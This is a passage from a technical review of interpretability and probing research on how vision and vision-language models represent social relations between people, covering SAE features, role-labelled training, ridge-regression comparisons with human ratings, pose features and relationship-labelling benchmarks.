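Fel and colleagues have good evidence that blocks suit some kinds of visual content. On artificial data with known factors, single blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variance of each factor, compared with about 53 percent for an ordinary SAE's features. This advantage was likely because they built the data to match the assumptions behind blocks. Their results on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, are more informative. Blocks described its activations in fewer bits than single directions did, and typically used between two and four dimensions even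 when allowed 16. The best single block also detected ImageNet classes better than the best single SAE feature.

These tests concern object classes and overall compression, but one published example is closer to a relation. Fel, Kowal and Byun's plain-language account of the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, shows a DINOv3 block for hands holding an object, where different positions in the block correspond to parts of the hand from wrist to fingertips. The example images can't show whether the block would activate without the object. Images of a hand curled around nothing would test that, and running the method on Zhou's pairs would test whether any block tracks distance.

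### Hands and objects in video

An ordinary SAE trained on video has also produced a candidate feature for a relation. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) studied V-JEPA 2, which learns from video by predicting its own internal representation of hidden regions. The clips came from Ego4D, a collection of first-person recordings. In half the clips, an object changes physically, for example in shape or texture, and annotators had marked when the change begins.

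Tjitrahardja ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by how much more active they were around that moment than during the rest of the clip. For each of the top ten, Tjitrahardja then watched five clips and kept a description only if the same pattern recurred in all five. Five of the ten features passed. The clearest, feature 3610, fired when a hand changed its grip on a nearby object or moved it. Others seemed to respond to a hand approaching an object or applying force to it.

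If the label is right, feature 3610 tracks how a hand and an object interact over time, not just whether both are present. Video makes such a feature easier to learn than photographs do, because the hand and the object move together. However, the label is based on only five clips, all chosen because an object changed in them and the feature peaked close to that change. Tjitrahardja did not review clips in which no object changed, where the feature might respond to any moving hand. The feature's strongest responses also cluster in the centre of the frame, where hands usually are in first-person video.

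A linear classifier that used the full set of SAE features to predict whether an object would change had an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.702 for one that used the original activations. The comparison isn't quite even, since the first classifier received 16 times as many inputs and the two used different training settings. It also doesn't test feature 3610 individually. Tjitrahardja did no causal tests and describes the labels as tentative. Testing the feature on clips of a hand passing close to an object without touching it, and of an object moving by itself, would help show whether it depends on the interaction.

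### Models trained on role labels

The models so far had to pick up any knowledge of roles from captions or raw images, but a network can also be trained directly on role labels. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2021) did this in *Grounded Situation Recognition with Transformers*, using SWiG, a dataset of about 125,000 images labelled with 504 verbs. Each verb has up to six roles; "catching", for example, has an agent, a caught item, a tool and a place. For every image, annotators named what fills each role and drew a box around it where possible. These are roles in an event, such as attacker and victim, rather than lasting roles such as parent.

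The network first predicts the verb, using a convolutional image network followed by attention layers. It then builds a query for each of the verb's roles by joining a learned vector for the verb to a learned vector for the role. Each query attends to the image and to the other queries, and the network uses the result to predict a noun and a bounding box. When Cho and colleagues supplied the correct verb, the network named the right noun for 74.1 percent of roles and also located it correctly for 57.5 percent. It got every noun and box right in 19.7 percent of images. When it had to choose the verb, it was correct for 40.6 percent of images.

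In one image of someone being apprehended, the attention maps for "agent" and "victim" focus on different people. A feature that only registers that two people are present couldn't produce this difference, so the network can assign people to opposite sides of a relation, at least in this example. But its design specifies the roles in advance and includes a separate query for each. CLIP's vision encoder has nothing comparable, so the result doesn't suggest that CLIP separates agents from victims by itself.

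As with nurses and scrubs, the query for "agent" may only detect a police uniform. Cho and colleagues found that the queries work slightly better when they include the verb, but the verb would help whether the network uses the interaction or the typical appearance of the people in it. A photograph of a plain-clothes officer arresting a security guard would separate the two explanations.

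## How model features compare with human judgements of social scenes

Researchers can also compare a network with human judgements without first naming any of its features. Participants watch short clips and rate, for example, whether the people in them face each other or communicate. Researchers then fit a linear model to predict these ratings from the network's activations.

### Predicting ratings from activations

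*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) used 250 three-second clips of everyday social situations. At least ten people rated each clip on eight scales, including how close together the people are, how much they face each other, whether they are communicating and whether they are acting jointly. The linear model had to predict the average rating.

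For an image network, the researchers took seven frames from each clip and averaged the activations. They compressed each layer to about 4,732 numbers, each a random mixture of the original activations. On 200 of the clips, they then fitted a ridge regression, which chooses the weights *w* that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{200} (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

where $x_i$ holds the numbers for clip *i*, $y_i$ is its average rating, and α sets the penalty on large weights. They chose the best layer using only these 200 clips. The score is the correlation, *r*, between the predicted and actual ratings on the other 50.

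A high score means that some weighted sum of the layer's activations follows the human rating. It doesn't identify a feature, because with 4,732 weights and 200 clips, many sets of weights fit equally well. The penalty also spreads weight across correlated inputs. If two inputs always have the same value and need a total weight of 0.8, the penalty is 0.64α when one input has all the weight and 0.32α when they share it equally. A good prediction of "facing" could therefore combine features for faces in profile, dinner tables and offices, without any feature for facing itself.

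A low score, like any weak probe result, doesn't prove that the information is missing. The information may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't use, or 200 clips may be too few to find the right weights.

### Image, video and language models on the same clips

Garcia and colleagues tested 348 image models, 8 video models and more than 20 language models. The language models received written captions instead of the clips. The table shows the correlations for the image model and the language model with the highest average scores.

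| Rating | CLIP ViT-L/14 (frames) | MiniLM-L6 (captions) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.771 | 0.764 |
| Distance between people | 0.660 | 0.664 |
| Facing each other | 0.781 | 0.534 |
| Communicating | 0.492 | 0.635 |
| Acting jointly | 0.319 | 0.583 |
| Pleasantness | 0.718 | 0.692 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.392 | 0.684 |

CLIP does well on whether people are facing each other, a relation between them, but poorly on whether they are acting jointly. Across the wider set of models, an image model had the top score on each of the three spatial ratings (scene size, distance and facing), and a language model had the top score on every other rating. On average, language models were significantly better than both image and video models at predicting joint action and emotional intensity.

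The comparison favours the language models, because a person had already watched each clip and described it. The people writing the captions were asked to describe "the actions and interactions of the people", which is why many captions of conversations contain the word "talking". Shuffling the words didn't significantly reduce the models' scores on most ratings, although it did for joint action. A language model can therefore predict that people are communicating without representing who is talking to whom.

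The captions' advantage also didn't extend to brain activity. Garcia and colleagues predicted the brain responses of four people who had watched the clips, and a language model wasn't the best predictor in any region they examined.

### Twelve numbers for position and direction

In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) propose that people make these judgements from the three-dimensional arrangement of bodies, and that most vision networks lack this information. They tested this on the same clips using five of the ratings.

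They first ran a model called 4D Humans, which estimates a three-dimensional body for each person in a video. It tends to treat a child as an adult who is further away, so they took each person's depth from a second model that accounts for age. This gave 45 joints per person, or 270 coordinates for two people (45 × 3 × 2), which they averaged over the clip.

They then reduced each person to six numbers, making 12 for the whole clip. Three give the position of the point midway between the eyes. The other three give the direction the person faces, calculated by averaging the vectors from the centre of the head to the nose and from the neck to the nose.

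The table compares the 270 joint coordinates with the 351 vision networks and shows how much the networks' scores rose on average when Qin and Isik added the 12 numbers to the network activations.

| Rating | Joints minus average network | Networks the joints beat | Average gain from adding 12 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.06 | 93% | 0.06 |
| Distance between people | 0.05 | 74% | 0.08 |
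| Facing each other | 0.25 | 99% | 0.29 |
| Communicating | 0.07 | 76% | 0.15 |
| Physical interaction | 0.27 | 98% | 0.08 |

The 12 numbers alone did almost as well as all the joints, with an average difference of 0.03. Without depth, the remaining eight numbers scored 0.29 lower than the joints on average.

Networks whose activations better predicted the 12 numbers also tended to match human ratings of facing and communicating more closely, with correlations across networks of 0.66 and 0.52. For the size of the scene, the correlation was 0.00. This supports Qin and Isik's explanation, because if some networks were simply better at everything, we would expect a correlation for scene size too.

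### Missing information or a poor readout

The results for 4D Humans are the strongest reason to doubt that the networks lack this information. Qin and Isik also predicted the ratings from this model's internal activations, and its best layer did worse than the average vision network on all five ratings. But the facing directions come from the model's output, so its activations must contain them in some form. The depths came from the other model, which may explain the poor result for distance but not for facing. Qin and Isik reasonably conclude that 4D Humans doesn't represent bodies explicitly in its activations, but this also means that a low score on this test can't show that the information is absent.

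The same problem affects the gains from adding the 12 numbers. A network might encode where people are facing, but in a way that the regression can't find among thousands of inputs with so few clips. Adding the 12 numbers, with their own penalty, would then raise the score even though the network already encoded the information. The gap also isn't universal among models. On Qin and Isik's clips, the CLIP model ViT-L/14 scored 0.776 for facing and the smaller ViT-B/32 scored 0.762.

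The small number of clips is a serious limitation. With 50 test clips, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.68. Qin and Isik excluded clips where the pose model failed, which left 177 for training and 47 for testing. With these clips and a slightly different fitting procedure, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 0.631 on communicating, versus 0.492 in Garcia and colleagues' study. This difference of 0.14 is twice the joints' advantage over the average network on the same rating.

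Only the joints' advantage on facing was statistically significant (p = 0.042), and it wouldn't remain significant after a standard correction for testing five ratings. The gains from adding the 12 numbers have much smaller p-values, but those tests compare hundreds of networks on the same 47 clips. If these clips happen to suit pose features, nearly every network will improve. The exclusions make this more likely, since the pose model tended to fail when one person hid another. It may miss scenes like the clinic photograph, in which an adult holds a child.

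It is also unclear what the regression learned from the 12 numbers. Suppose two people stand side by side, and +1 means looking right and −1 means looking left. They face each other if the person on the left has +1 and the other has −1, and they are back to back if the signs are reversed. Unless the data always list the two people in the same order, such as left to right, each arrangement gives (+1, −1) as often as (−1, +1), and no weighted sum of positions and directions can tell the two arrangements apart.

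The regression could still use depth as a shortcut. Two people looking at the camera both have a large depth component in their facing direction, while two people in profile have values near zero. A weighted sum can use this difference to rule out people posing for the camera, which might explain much of the advantage of three dimensions over two. A model that relied on this shortcut would wrongly give people standing back to back a high rating for facing each other, so clips of people in that position would test for it.

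Another analysis by Qin and Isik makes a shortcut more plausible. They removed from the joint data everything that the facing directions could linearly predict, and what remained still predicted the facing ratings with a correlation of 0.68. When they also removed the positions, the correlation fell to 0.08. In these clips, then, people's positions alone are a good guide to whether they face each other.

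A better test of the explanation would be to train a probe to predict the 12 numbers from each network's activations on thousands of new clips. The pose models can label the clips automatically, so this needs no human raters. If the probe worked well, the networks would have the information, and the problem would be the readout. For now, the evidence supports the weaker claim that pose is hard to read linearly from most networks using about 200 examples.

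### Training on human similarity judgements

In *Aligning Video Models with Human Social Judgments via Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Garcia and Isik (2025) tried to make social information easier to read by training on human judgements. They collected 49,484 judgements by showing people three of the 250 clips at a time and asking them to "focus on what the people are doing" and pick the odd one out.

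Their main training loss for one judgement is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\{0,\; d(i,j) - d(i,k) + 0.2\}$$

where *k* is the odd one out, *i* and *j* are the other two clips, and *d* is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the model's vectors. Suppose the clips show a mother lifting her toddler, a nurse bandaging a child and two men carrying a sofa, and the participant picks the sofa. If the mother is at a distance of 0.5 from the nurse and 0.4 from the sofa, the loss is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3. Training brings the mother and nurse closer together until the sofa is at least 0.2 further away. This judgement would teach the model that both women are caring for a child, but it gives it no reason to distinguish their roles.

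A second loss raises the correlation between the model's distances and the human ones over many pairs. For the 50 test clips, the table shows the squared rank correlation between human and model similarity, followed by how often the model matched the human choice.

| Model | Squared correlation before | After | Choices matched before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | 0.102 | 0.162 | 63.6% | 74.5% |
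| V-JEPA 2 | 0.087 | 0.172 | 60.1% | 71.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.058 | 0.165 | 63.9% | 70.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.127 | 0.156 | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| VideoMAE | 0.087 | 0.124 | 66.8% | 64.6% |

The correlation rose for all five models, but CLIP and VideoMAE matched slightly fewer choices. The correlations are low partly because the data are sparse. The test clips form 1,225 pairs, but there are only 368 test judgements, so each pair appears less than once on average.

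Before this training, the best caption model scored 0.134, higher than any of the video models, so captions might have been a good enough training signal. Garcia and Isik tested this by training V-JEPA 2.1 to match a language model's vectors for the captions. It scored only 0.123, compared with 0.165 when trained on human judgements.

The training made only some social information easier to read from the features. With TimeSformer, linear probes improved most for pleasantness and dominance (the power dynamic between the people). Communication improved modestly and emotional intensity hardly changed. With V-JEPA 2.1, pleasantness, dominance and emotional intensity improved, while communication declined slightly. Each clip has a single dominance rating, so predicting it doesn't require the model to represent which person is in charge.

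A test on cartoons of moving triangles gives better evidence about relations, because triangles have no clothes or facial expressions. Garcia and Isik used features from V-JEPA 2.1 to classify the interactions as friendly, neutral or adversarial. After the training on human judgements, accuracy on 100 new videos rose from 55 to 81 percent, close to the 83 percent agreement among people. The improvement must come largely from how the shapes move. However, an "adversarial" label doesn't indicate which triangle is the attacker.

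Training can also make social information harder to read from a model's features. *SocialFusion* (Tahboub, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the image encoders of three vision-language models before and after joint training with a language model. Each encoder was used to predict where a person in a photograph is looking. After joint training, the average error rose from 0.140 to 0.184 of the image's size for Qwen2-VL and from 0.107 to 0.138 for MolmoE, whose encoder started as CLIP. It barely changed for Sail-VL (0.108 to 0.110). Linear probes also did worse on other social tasks.

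### Naming the relationship between two people

A model seems able to name relationships even after its encoder loses gaze information. Tahboub and colleagues fine-tuned the language half of each model jointly on five social tasks, one of which used the six relationship labels from Li and colleagues' dataset. Qwen2-VL, whose encoder had lost the most gaze information, had the highest mean average precision for relationships, at 95.2. Li and colleagues' best network scored 68.3 in 2018, though the two figures may come from different parts of the dataset.

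Models without this special training are less accurate. In *VeilLens*, a study of what strangers could infer from shared photographs, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) tested four commercial models on 1,109 pairs of people from the same dataset. They marked each pair with boxes and asked the models to identify the relationship. They also report accuracy with the labels merged into three groups: intimate (friends, family and couples), non-intimate (professional and commercial) and no relationship.

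| Model | Six labels | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 73.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 68.3% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 35.8% | 40.8% |

The last row is calculated from the number of pairs with each label. All four models do much better than that, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer models that may do even better. Some of the errors may be defensible, given how often the annotators disagreed.

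Merging the six relationship labels into three groups reduced GPT-5.2's error rate surprisingly little, from 27.1 to 21.7 percent of pairs. Most of its mistakes therefore confuse different kinds of relationships, such as friends and colleagues, rather than similar ones, such as friends and family.

Jin and colleagues then anonymized the faces of each pair, and accuracy on the six labels fell to between 4.1 and 5.8 percent. This drop doesn't show how much the faces contributed, because a model that ignored the image and always answered "professional" would have scored 35.8 percent. The models therefore can't simply have been guessing among the labels. They may have declined to answer, or the edits may have disrupted the task in some other way.

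A correct answer is poor evidence about the features behind it. If a model labels an adult and child on a sofa "family", its image encoder might have a feature for parents with children, or its language model might combine separate features for an adult, a child and a living room. The model may also answer "family" for almost any adult with a child, including a nurse with a child in a clinic.

The wording of the question can influence the answer too. *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark of interactions in video, reports a "social-first bias" in vision-language models. They tend to interpret interactions with both social and physical signals as social, and the term the question uses for the interaction can reinforce this. A question about the relationship between two people may make a model more likely to report one, much as Qwen called most scenes with a distant worker hazardous when asked about danger.

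The father in borrowed scrubs would be a useful test here too. If a model still labelled him and his son "family", researchers could check whether suppressing either a candidate "parent" feature or a candidate "child" feature changed the label to "professional".
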